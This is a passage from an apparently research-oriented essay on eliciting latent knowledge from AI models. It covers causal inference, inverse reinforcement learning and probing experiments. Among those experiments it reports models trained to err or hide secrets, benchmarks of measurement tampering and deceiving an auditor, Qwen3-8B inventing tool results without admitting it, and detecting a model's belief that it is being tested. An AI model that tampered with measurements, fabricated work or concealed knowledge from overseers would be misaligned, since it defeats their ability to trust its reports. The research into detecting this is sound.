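Causal inference is still possible under the theorem, as Bareinboim and colleagues point out, because a few assumptions about the model can let us infer facts about one layer from data about another. If we know that the owner thinks the image has no effect on the diamond, and that no background factor affects both, we can work out the rest from her predictions.

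Sometimes a weaker assumption is enough. Take the owner whose model also includes tampering, T, which she treats as unrelated to the diamond, D. Once she sees an image, C, learning that someone had tampered would lower her probability of a diamond from 0.998 to 0.9. If C were a cause of D or of T, this pattern could arise only through a coincidence in the numbers. Someone willing to assume that there are no such coincidences can infer from her predictions alone that, in her model, the image does not cause the diamond. This inference is not possible when the model includes only D and C, because the pattern cannot occur.

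An investigator might also be able to learn the coarse model from data instead of from the person. *Neural Causal Abstractions* addresses the problem that definitions of abstraction start from two given models, while an investigator usually has neither. In its example, an economist combines consumer spending, investment, government spending, imports and exports into gross domestic product. She supplies a diagram of which coarse variables may affect which, and trains a network to fit the observed data within those constraints. When the diagram and the data together determine the effect of an intervention, the trained model can predict it.

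For the vault, this would answer the wrong question. The economist decides how to combine the detailed variables before she fits the model, and that decision is the state map in dispute here. Even with the right map, she would get a coarse model that is true of the world and leaves out the owner's mistakes. That model could replace the owner's beliefs as a standard, but it could not reveal them.

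### Choices

Actions are interventions, so people's choices are evidence of what they believe interventions would do. An owner who wants her diamond safe would pay someone to splice a picture into the feed if she believed the image-first model, but would hire a guard if she believed the diamond-first model.

We can't infer an owner's beliefs from her payment for the splice unless we know her goals, because an owner with the diamond-first model might also pay if she wants to fool her insurer. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys two fields, one in economics and one in machine learning, that try to work backwards from choices. Both describe a decision maker by her reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, her discount factor for future rewards, and her beliefs p(s'|s, a) about which state will follow. These beliefs are about the results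 of her own interventions, so they include part of what the vault test needs.

Even a perfectly rational person's behaviour does not determine all of this. With |S| states and |A| actions, Rawat and Rust count 1 + |S|(|A| − 1) + |S|²|A| unknowns, while behaviour provides only |S|(|A| − 1) numbers. With ten states and two actions, that is 211 unknowns and ten numbers.

If we know what a person wants, we can infer their beliefs from their choices. Rawat and Rust mention a study of professional tennis players in which the researchers assumed that a server cares only about winning the game. By also restricting the form the beliefs could take, the researchers could estimate how servers thought the direction of a serve affected their chances.

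A more common assumption, called rational expectations, is that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. It makes estimation much easier but is useless here because it assumes that the mistakes do not exist. Experiments can recover an agent's rewards, up to a constant, from its behaviour in two environments that work differently enough, but this again requires an agent who chooses well given correct beliefs.

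In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop the assumption that people choose well. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which is a function from reward functions to policies. A policy is a complete rule for which action to take in each state. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer who knows the person's policy π perfectly looks for a pair (p, R) with p(R) = π.

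Their first theorem is that every reward function belongs to some such pair. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always returns π. Watching the person in more situations cannot help, because the observer already knows what she would do in all of them. Whatever an AI does on her behalf, its loss is at least half the worst possible under some reward function consistent with her behaviour.

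The natural reply is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it, and argue as follows:

1. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy, and this takes only a short program. No pair that fits can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Some absurd pairs can be built from the policy by short programs. One combines the planner that always returns π with a reward of zero. Another gives a reward of 1 for doing whatever π prescribes and 0 for anything else, and a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
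3. These absurd pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit.

Simplicity also fails to distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposite. If the sign of every reward is reversed and the planner reverses the signs back before it chooses, the behaviour stays the same. Describing this reward and planner takes at most the few extra symbols needed for the two reversals.

All of this assumes a programming language in which such operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that any reasonable account of a person is more complex than the absurd ones. They support this by pointing out how much detail a reasonable account needs. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine.

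That shows that the reasonable account is complicated, but not that it is more complicated than the simplest program for the behaviour. Human behaviour is complicated too, and the shortest program that generates it may well use something like goals and a flawed way of pursuing them. In that case, strictly choosing the shortest program would find the right pair. But that pair would be only a few symbols shorter than the pair with reversed signs, and which one is shorter could depend on the programming language.

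### From goals to concepts

The argument was made for goals. To apply it to concepts, we can match its parts with the vault:

| Goals | Concepts |
|---|---|
| reward function | the human model, including what each variable refers to |
| planner | the reasoning that turns this model and the evidence into an answer |
| policy | the person's answer to every question about every piece of footage |

The theorem about reward functions fully applies here. Any human model fits any set of answers if we allow reasoning that ignores the model. We therefore can't learn anything from the answers about what "diamond" refers to without assuming something about how people reason.

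The absurd pairs carry over as well. In one of them, the planner always gets the highest reward because the reward is for doing what the person does anyway. This corresponds to reading the person as never making a mistake, because "diamond" refers to whatever she would call a diamond. An emulating map is correct under this reading. The reading is easy to build from her answers, so it is among the simplest under the same assumption about programming languages. Here too, it is only a conjecture that the right reading is more complex.

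The reversal of signs has a counterpart here, but it matters less. The counterpart is an owner whose variable D is 1 when the vault is empty, and who reverses it whenever she speaks. If an AI learns both the variable and her habit of speech, the two reversals cancel and she hears the right answer. With goals they do not cancel, because an AI meant to avoid the person's mistakes keeps the reward function and discards the planner.

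Another difference is that Armstrong and Mindermann's observer sees only behaviour, while the vault's engineers can also examine the AI model. Examining the model rules out readings that match nothing in it, but does not rule out the one that matters, because D' and max(D', K) are both in the model.

An assumption about when people are right would separate these readings. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because observation cannot establish them. In the vault example, we could assume that a person who has felt for the diamond with her hand knows whether it is there. If she then calls the vault empty while the camera still shows a diamond, the reading "whatever looks like a diamond on camera" implies that she is wrong, which contradicts our assumption. People probably agree on assumptions like this more readily than on which of their choices are irrational.

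The assumptions don't have to be exactly right either. For the most common models of human choice, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives how far a person can depart from the model before it leads to false conclusions about her goals. A similar analysis for concepts would show how unreliable an inspection could be before the vault test rejected the wrong map.

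### Asking "what if"

The most direct method is to ask the owner, "If someone spliced a picture of a diamond into the feed, how likely is it that the vault would contain a diamond?" An owner with the diamond-first model answers 0.902, and one with the image-first model answers 1. This one answer distinguishes the two models, which no number of ordinary predictions could do, because the question is about an intervention.

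Each yes-or-no variable can be set to 1, set to 0 or left alone, so with ten variables we could ask about 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. But we can ask about one mechanism at a time if we know which variables the owner thinks directly cause which others, and if she thinks each mechanism keeps working when someone changes another. If each variable has at most two direct causes, 40 questions would cover all ten mechanisms.

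People seem able to answer such questions by running a model in their heads. Gerstenberg (2024), in *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition*, writes that this requires a mental model that can generate events, the ability to change something in it, and the ability to simulate what follows. The tutorial by Tsirtsis, Gerstenberg and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), *Counterfactuals in Minds and Machines*, illustrates this with billiard balls. Ball A hits ball B, and B goes through a gate. To judge whether A caused this, a person imagines the scene without A several times, because she is unsure of the details, and considers how often B would have missed.

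Psychologists have also found that people largely distinguish between observing something and intervening on it. When asked to imagine that a sprinkler had not gone off, they do not conclude that there was no fire to set it off.

However, the owner's answers cover only changes that someone can describe. If neither she nor the interviewer knows that attacks on the camera's memory exist, the interviewer can't ask about them. A general question about anything that might make the camera show a diamond, whether or not one is there, gives her prediction for do(C = 1), but the intervention map must still specify which changes in the AI model count as do(C = 1).

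Coverage would be worse if people came up with the scenarios themselves. According to Tsirtsis and colleagues, people tend to imagine alternatives to events that were unusual, recent or under someone's control. They also do so after something goes wrong. In reports of near misses, for example, pilots describe what would have prevented them and then how they plan to act differently. When a theft behind a screen succeeds, the day looks ordinary, so people have no such thoughts.

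The answers can also be unreliable. Experiments have shown that the form of the question affects both the average answer and how much people disagree. In one, people gave lower and more varied ratings when predicting the effect of a possible cause than when identifying the cause from the effect. For the vault, the two questions would be whether a diamond would produce an image and whether an image came from a diamond.

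Other researchers ask for the whole structure at once. *A comparison of methods to elicit causal structure* has people describe how common artifacts work, either by answering counterfactual questions about one link at a time or by drawing the whole causal graph with an online tool called Loopy. The study compares the two methods using signal detection theory, which measures the ability to tell real links from absent ones separately from a general readiness to report links. In the vault, a missing link between screens and images makes the human model incomplete, while an imaginary link from images to diamonds would make it favour the feed-reading map.

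People may not know enough about a complicated system to run the simulation. Amemiya, Heyman and Walker (2024) consider public health policies in a pandemic, where people would have to work out how many cases there would have been without the policy. People typically lack the causal knowledge to do this, and they cannot observe the same society with and without the policy. If the owner's answers depend on the wording or on a guess, she may have no settled belief about the mechanism. The engineers should then leave that mechanism out of the test or allow it a wide margin.

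### Emulating the answers

Once engineers have people's answers to "what if" questions, they might train the reporter to match them. This would undo much of the benefit, because a reporter can emulate these answers as well as ordinary ones. Gerstenberg's model already predicts people's judgments by simulating how they imagine alternative outcomes, and a capable AI could do the same.

Suppose engineers tell the AI about every picture they splice into the feed for training, so that its model contains a variable J that is 1 when someone has announced a change to the feed. An emulating map can then read the diamond from the image when J = 0. When J = 1, it can ignore the image and report a diamond with probability 0.902, as the owner would. This map agrees with her about every announced splice, but when a thief secretly puts up a screen, J is 0 and the map reports that the diamond is safe.

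This map treats the description of a change as further evidence for working out what a person would conclude. The results of Friedl and colleagues on training from feedback therefore also apply to "what if" answers used as labels. These answers are more useful as a standard for unannounced changes that the engineers make inside the AI model. After such a splice, the map above has J = 0, reads the forced image, and fails. Keeping the answers out of training is safer still, since a map that has learned them may detect other signs of a test.

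### What "diamond" means

All these answers are about diamonds only if the owner uses the word "diamond" for diamonds. Philosophers of mind discuss a version of this problem that doesn't involve AI. On a simple causal theory, a thought refers to whatever regularly causes it. Horses cause people to think "horse", but so do cows on dark nights. The theory then implies that "horse" means "horse or cow on a dark night", and that a person who thinks "horse" on seeing such a cow has made no mistake. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem (a disjunction is a statement with "or").

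The scene-reading map gives "diamond" a meaning of this kind. Both diamonds and screens make the owner think "diamond", so the simple theory implies that her word means "diamond or screen". For variables that are 0 or 1, "or" is the maximum, so this meaning is max(D', K).

Fred Dretske, in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), proposed that a concept gets its meaning while a person is learning it. A teacher makes sure that only real horses get the label, and any later use that breaks this pattern is an error. Fodor objected that Dretske considered only the cases that happened to come up during learning. If a cow on a dark night had appeared during the lessons, the pupil would have thought "horse". Training a reporter only on scenes without screens has the same weakness.

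Fodor's own solution, in *Psychosemantics* (1987), and *A Theory of Content* (1990), is called asymmetric dependence. Applied to the vault, it has three conditions for the owner's word to mean diamond:

1. Diamonds regularly cause her to think "diamond".
2. Other things, such as pictures on screens, may cause this too.
3. The connection between those other things and the word depends on the connection between diamonds and the word, and not the other way round.

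To check the third condition, we imagine breaking each connection. If the owner learned to spot screens, she would stop calling the pictures on them "diamonds" but would still use the word for diamonds. If she stopped using the word for diamonds, perhaps because she had switched languages, she would stop using it for the pictures too. The mistaken use therefore depends on the correct one, so "diamond" means diamond.

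Fodor's test for error is interventional, but it intervenes on the person rather than on the AI model. It changes the rule that connects what the owner encounters with the word she uses, whereas an intervention such as do(K = 1) sets a variable and leaves her use of words unchanged.

One objection is that the test may pick out appearances instead of things. Suppose the owner can learn about the vault only through the camera. If she stopped using "diamond" for things that look like diamonds on camera, she would stop using it for diamonds too. But if diamonds began to look like coal, she would still use it for anything that looked the way diamonds used to. Her use of the word for diamonds now depends on her use of it for things that look like diamonds, rather than the reverse, so by this test "diamond" means "looks like a diamond on camera".

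Fodor replied that people can usually detect a thing in an open-ended number of ways, and that no single appearance is essential. An owner who can also open the vault will still identify diamonds by hand after she stops trusting the camera. But if she stopped using the word for diamonds, the camera's picture would no longer make her think of the word. The word's connection with diamonds is then the basic one again. This agrees with what happened when the human model gained an inspection that a screen could not forge. It also has the same limit, since a replica that passes every check she could make would still count as a diamond.

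Another objection is that the dependence may presuppose the meaning it is supposed to explain. Pictures would lose the label if diamonds did, naturally because the owner takes the pictures for diamonds, but this explanation already assumes that her word means diamond. Fodor held that the conditions specify only which connections depend on which, without mentioning meaning, even if meaning is what makes them true. Critics doubt that anything other than meaning could guarantee the right pattern of dependence.

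A third difficulty arises for people who learned a word from fakes. Lynne Rudder Baker described someone who has met only robot cats and then meets a real one. Similarly, if the owner had only ever seen glass replicas, her use of "diamond" for replicas would not depend on any experience with diamonds. It would then be unclear whether the word means diamond, replica or either.

The main problem for a working test is that nobody can cut one of these connections in a person's mind and watch what happens to the others. The claims people withdraw give indirect evidence. If the owner says the vault is full, then opens it, finds a screen and withdraws the claim, she evidently did not mean "diamond or screen". Asking her beforehand whether she would withdraw it gives similar evidence without a theft, at least for deceptions she can imagine.

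This evidence can be useful even when her beliefs about mechanisms are wrong, as with the person who thinks that a drug that lowers a fever also cures the infection. The commuting test favoured reading "recovered" as "seems better", because that reading made her belief true. But if she would take the word back on seeing a positive swab, her use of it for patients whose temperature has merely dropped depends on her use of it for patients who are free of the virus. In that case, "recovered" means that the virus is gone, and her belief about the drug is false. A parent who cares only about the child's comfort might see the same swab and still call the child recovered, and for that parent "seems better" would be the correct translation.

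## What experiments on neural networks have tested

Experiments can partly answer whether training tends to produce translating or emulating reporters. Researchers need a network that represents the truth in cases where the expected answer is false, and they need to know the truth themselves. The easiest way to meet both requirements is to train a network to make mistakes.

### Models with planted errors

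Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned language models on questions that mention a character. The models learned to answer correctly when the character was Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it was Bob. For example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, and places a city in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich. They fine-tuned eight base models separately on each of twelve sets of questions, producing 96 models.

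The reporter was a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations at one layer. Mallen and colleagues trained it on Alice's prompts, where the correct answer and the answer the model is about to give are the same. Testing the probe on Bob's prompts then shows which of the two it has learned.

The measure of success was the probability that a probe scores a random true case above a random false one (the AUROC), so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The most demanding test applied a probe trained on Alice's easiest questions to Bob's hardest. A probe trained to give Bob's answers scored 0.53 on Bob's hardest questions, and a probe trained on correct answers scored 0.87 on Alice's hardest. The best transferred probe scored 0.79, closing about 75 per cent of the gap between those two scores. Without the restriction on difficulty, it closed 89 per cent of the gap.

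A probe trained on Bob's own prompts, but with the correct answers as labels, closed 98 per cent of the gap, so the activations contained more information about the correct answers than the transferred probes recovered. Probes in the middle layers usually tracked the correct answer, while some in later layers tracked the model's upcoming output. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommend using the earliest layer at which a probe performs nearly as well on its training questions as it does at its best layer.

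Training a probe this way applies an observational criterion, so it could still produce a reporter that emulates human error. In these experiments, the probes usually reported the truth rather than Bob's errors. However, the models had learned from ordinary text before they learned Bob's mistakes, and most of the fine-tuning adjusted only a small set of added weights. When Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights instead, the best probe closed 69 per cent of the gap, down from 76 per cent.

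The name Bob in the prompt also signals when the model should err. An owner who cannot see behind a screen makes the same mistake whatever name is in the prompt. Mallen and colleagues recognise this limit, noting that a model might always use a mechanism that does not track the truth and that goes wrong only on questions people cannot check.

They also tried to detect untruthful answers without correcting them. They recorded probe outputs at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual the pattern was on harder ones. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of about 0.95. Detection was weaker on question sets where the model had barely learned to treat Bob differently, so the detector was probably responding to more than the name.

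### The vault in code

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, turned Christiano and colleagues' vault into short Python programs. The vault is a list that initially contains a diamond. A protector and a robber each run a few lines of code, and three print statements then report measurements of the contents: the greatest shine of any item, the greatest hardness of any item, and a description that should include the word "Diamond". Code can fake all three measurements. For example, one line can leave behind a rock as hard as a diamond, and another can make the description mention a diamond whatever the vault contains.

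A language model first learns to predict the measurements. The task is then to distinguish real positives, where all three measurements are positive and the diamond is there, from fake positives, where all three are positive but the diamond is gone. The training data are 5,000 trusted programs, whose simple actions never produce a fake positive, and 20,000 untrusted programs, of which 40 per cent are real positives and 10 per cent are fake positives. The training process does not receive the true labels for the untrusted programs. A reporter that learned "all three measurements are positive" would fit everything it was shown, as an emulating map would.

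One of the more successful techniques trains a probe on activations to recognise programs whose measurements disagree, which suggests that someone forged some measurements but missed others. The hope is that the probe will also recognise complete forgeries. The inspection in the earlier vault example, which the screen could not forge, served a similar purpose. Here, if the probe generalises as hoped, an effect has to escape forgery in only some of the training examples.

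Four techniques beat the simple baselines on the vault programs, though the paper is inconsistent about how close they came to a probe trained on the true labels. Results were worse on a second dataset of GPT-4-written stories about an AI system that must earn a certain profit and may deceive the auditor instead. Looking for signs of tampering again worked best but was far from perfect. Some probes trained only on trusted stories scored below 0.5, which means they tended to rate the fakes above the genuine cases.

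No technique closed much of the gap on a dataset about whether a function that passes its tests is correct. The underlying model was poor at predicting the test results, and Roger and colleagues were unsure whether predicting them requires working out if the function is correct. If it doesn't, the model may never compute the fact that the reporter is supposed to report. Mallen and colleagues regard these models as a less faithful analogue of a capable but untrusted AI, because Roger and colleagues did not fine-tune the true answers into them.

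### Secrets and fabrications

Later experiments have trained models to conceal something. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to give hints about a secret word that appeared in neither its prompts nor its training data. They recovered the word both by prompting and by examining activations. Their *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, published later that year, extended this to three families of models, including one that tailors its replies to a female user but denies knowing the user's gender. In every setting, the best techniques were to write the first words of the model's reply and let the model finish it, without examining activations.

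*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model instead of a separate reporter. *MechELK* (2026) describes a procedure that locates a candidate representation, uses causal probing to rule out spurious correlations, and elicits the model's latent knowledge. The procedure identified such knowledge in 78.3 per cent of cases where the model's output was wrong or evasive.

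Experiments with secret-keeping models test whether a method can reveal what a model withholds. They provide little evidence about emulation, because a person who reads the conversation has no false belief about the secret word, so a reporter has no human error to copy.

A test from November 2026 is more like the tampered vault. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave the language model Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that a broken tool made impossible. They kept the conversations in which it made up a result without admitting it, where a trusting reader would think it had done the work. They turned activations from the made-up passage into text with a natural language autoencoder, the pair of models that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced. Some descriptions suggested that Qwen represented the result as invented, with phrases such as "mock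 license records". The scores varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing did not use this test to compare versions of the method.

### Changing what a network represents

All of these tests read a network without changing it. In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) introduce causes through the training text. They used a small language model trained on programs that steer a robot around an eight-by-eight grid. Each training example contained the first grid, the last grid and the six to ten actions between them. The intermediate grids are latent variables, which they tried to read from the activations with a probe.

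A high score might reflect the probe's own ability to work out the grids. To control for this, Jin and Rinard train a second probe to recover the grids that would result from different rules, M′, in place of the true rules, M. Let acc(A, B) be the accuracy when the language model learned from text produced under rules A and the probe learns grids computed under rules B. The language model's contribution is then

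acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M)

Measuring this directly would mean training the language model again on text from M′. A second probe is enough if the alternative rules are the easier ones to probe for, in the sense that acc(M, M′) is at least as large as acc(M′, M). In that case,

acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M) ≥ acc(M, M) − acc(M, M′)

If the right-hand side is positive, the left-hand side must be too. Jin and Rinard conclude from their measurements that the language model represented the intermediate grids and that its representations extended to new sequences of actions.

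They also distinguish grids that the training text determines from grids on which two sets of rules could disagree even though both fit all the text. A probe can be trained on the first kind and tested on the second. The vault's recorded images likewise leave some facts undetermined. But the control requires someone to write down both the true rules and an alternative, and it intervenes only on the rules behind the text. It does not change a grid inside the network and observe what follows.

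Mallen and colleagues did change activations. They took the direction w that a probe had learned, scaled to length 1, and reflected each activation h about the average activation μ along that direction:

h′ = h − 2⟨h − μ, w⟩w

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which measures how far h lies from the average in the direction w. An activation well on the "true" side moves to the same distance on the "false" side, and its other components don't change.

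This test distinguished two probes that had closed similar shares of the gap on Bob's hardest questions: 68 per cent for a probe trained by logistic regression, and 69 per cent for one that used the difference between the average activations for true and false cases. The model's answers depended far more on the second probe's direction than on the first's. The effects were relatively small in the middle layers, where the probes were best at tracking the truth.

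The second probe's greater influence does not make it a better translation. Bob's verdict on a sum depends on whether the first digit is one too high, so changing a variable that represents only whether the sum is right should affect Alice's answers but not Bob's, while changing one that represents the answer the model is about to give should affect both. Mallen and colleagues scored the altered answers in Bob's prompts against Bob's own labels, so a large effect there could well come from a direction that tracks the model's output.

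The experiment also stopped at the altered answer, whereas Demski's procedure would go on to question the reporter about the changed state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' edit to the rule about odd and even numbers is still the closest result.

Interventions can also test whether a reporter depends on the activations at all. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that ranks candidate phrases by how well they match an activation. As a control, the researchers keep the candidates fixed and swap in an activation from a different text to see whether the ranking changes.

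Bazzani and Mossing instead inject one of 58 concepts into Qwen's activations and check whether the description mentions it. Because the input text stays the same, a reporter that only reconstructs the text should miss the concept. To reduce false statements, they added a short training phase in which a judge rewarded claims it could verify and penalised claims it could show to be false. This made the descriptions more accurate about the text but less sensitive to injected concepts. Such a reward may favour describing the input over describing the activation, because the judge can check only the input.

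### Reading the activations or guessing from the input

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, ran the most direct controls on explainers, which are models that describe activations. They first gave questions from earlier studies, such as which currency a country has, to a model that saw only the input text. With Llama 3.1 8B, the text-only model answered 64 per cent correctly, the same as an explainer trained by the LatentQA method. With Ministral 8B, the text-only model answered 68 per cent correctly and the explainer 61 per cent.

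In a second control, they trained a network to reconstruct the input text from the activations and had a language model answer the questions from the reconstruction. This method scored 82 per cent on currencies, where the explainer scored 79, and 76 per cent on which sport an athlete plays, where the explainer scored 84. Good scores on these questions therefore do not show that an explainer extracts anything from the activations beyond the input text.

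The third control used facts that no model could have met before. Li and colleagues invented people with made-up countries, foods and games, and fine-tuned the target model (the one whose activations are explained) on their biographies. The input contained a person's name but not the facts. In further experiments, they taught the facts to the explainer as well, or to the explainer alone:

| Model that has learned the facts | Explainer's accuracy across six attributes | Accuracy if it reported only what the target knows |
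|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0% | high |
| Target and explainer | 15–33% | high |
| Explainer only | 12–45% | 0% |

The last two rows come from a version with at most ten possible answers per attribute, so an explainer that had the list could guess right about one time in ten. Even so, the explainer was about as accurate when the target had none of the facts as when it had them, which means its answers came from its own information. This is emulation with the explainer in place of the person, because the answer is what the explainer would infer from the input.

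*Activation Oracles* reports somewhat better results on a similar test, with real foods and games assigned to invented people. The oracle was trained to read the original model and was not trained on the biographies, so it could not have learned the facts from them directly. On the open models, accuracy rose from about 5 per cent without training to about 14 per cent with the full training mix. On Claude Haiku 3.5 it reached 35 per cent, although the different training mixes gave about the same accuracy.

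It is unclear how high these scores could go. The open models answered over 80 per cent of open questions about the people correctly, but did little better than chance when the researchers rephrased the questions as yes-or-no ones, so the facts may not be firmly represented. With the models that hide a secret word, the oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. The word was not in the input, so the oracle must have got at least some information from the activations.

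*Building Better Activation Oracles* tries to build the control into the questions. A language model splits a passage of the target model's reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part that should be hard to answer from the text of the first. Replacing the older LatentQA questions with these raised the score on the paper's benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance, and further changes raised it to 0.435. One task asked the oracle to explain why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. With activations from the last 50 tokens (words or pieces of words), the original oracle scored 2.10 out of 5, better than the target model did when given the full text and the same question. With only the last activation, the oracle scored 1.26.

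Bazzani and Mossing looked for facts that a model represents but cannot report. They asked Qwen3-8B for the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, Qwen answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than Qwen from the text alone. The descriptions therefore revealed facts that Qwen could not report, though a stronger model could have inferred them from the text.

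Another of their tests concerned the cause of Qwen's answer, which is not a fact about the text. Qwen saw thirty multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the right option, then one in which it marked a wrong option. When Qwen got the last question wrong, the researchers removed the square and asked again to see whether the hint had caused the mistake. A judge then tried to tell from the description of an activation whether Qwen had followed the hint. Descriptions became more useful for this early in training, but neither more training nor any of the improvements to the method helped further. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done under different conditions. They cite the finding that reading activations did not help agents predict the effects of changes to a prompt.

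According to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), these reporters' answers also do not indicate how certain they are, and in one set of safety tests, about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. Repeating the question helps somewhat. In one secret-word test, *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports 46.6 per cent accuracy for single answers. Requiring at least eight of ten answers to agree left only 19.4 per cent of cases, but 94.3 per cent of those answers were right. This filters out random guesses but not emulated human errors, which a reporter would repeat every time.

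Neither a confident answer from an oracle nor a missing one is conclusive. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation represents from what an oracle can put into words, so an oracle's failure to mention a theft would not show that the network did not represent it.

### What the researchers already knew

In all of these experiments, the researchers could know the correct answers. Mallen and colleagues wrote Bob's rules, Roger and colleagues could run the code in the vault, Jin and Rinard could compute every grid, and Li and colleagues made up the people. They needed the correct answers to score their reporters, but some of this knowledge also influenced their methods. Mallen and colleagues' rule for choosing a layer uses only Alice's prompts, but they justify it partly by errors at later layers on Bob's prompts. Roger and colleagues used the true labels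 of untrusted programs to choose which techniques to present in the main part of their paper. If a theft had gone unnoticed, researchers would not have the correct answer to use for scoring reporters or choosing methods.

The researchers also chose variables that people can name, such as a sum, a currency or a secret word. None of these experiments involves a case like the unknown attack on the camera's memory, where people would first have to decide whether a variable counts as tampering. Mallen and colleagues suggest some properties that might help people recognise truth without a label. It should agree with human judgment in cases where people are confident, be useful for prediction or some other task, and stay consistent when the question is rephrased. A good emulation of a consistent person could also have all of these properties.

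Independent evidence sometimes emerges later. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, descriptions of its activations suggested that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to find training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies, a plausible source of the behaviour.

The researchers had no such record when they asked whether a model held an unstated belief that it was being tested, so they compared conversations in which people would expect the belief to differ. The descriptions mentioned testing more often for evaluations than for real use, and less often after the researchers rewrote the evaluations to be more realistic. The rewriting is an interventional test, and its human model is the expectation that realism lowers suspicion. But a reporter that ignored the model's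 beliefs and judged only how artificial the text looked would also pass. Distinguishing it from a reporter that translates the model's beliefs would require a conversation that looks artificial to people but that the model is known to believe is real.
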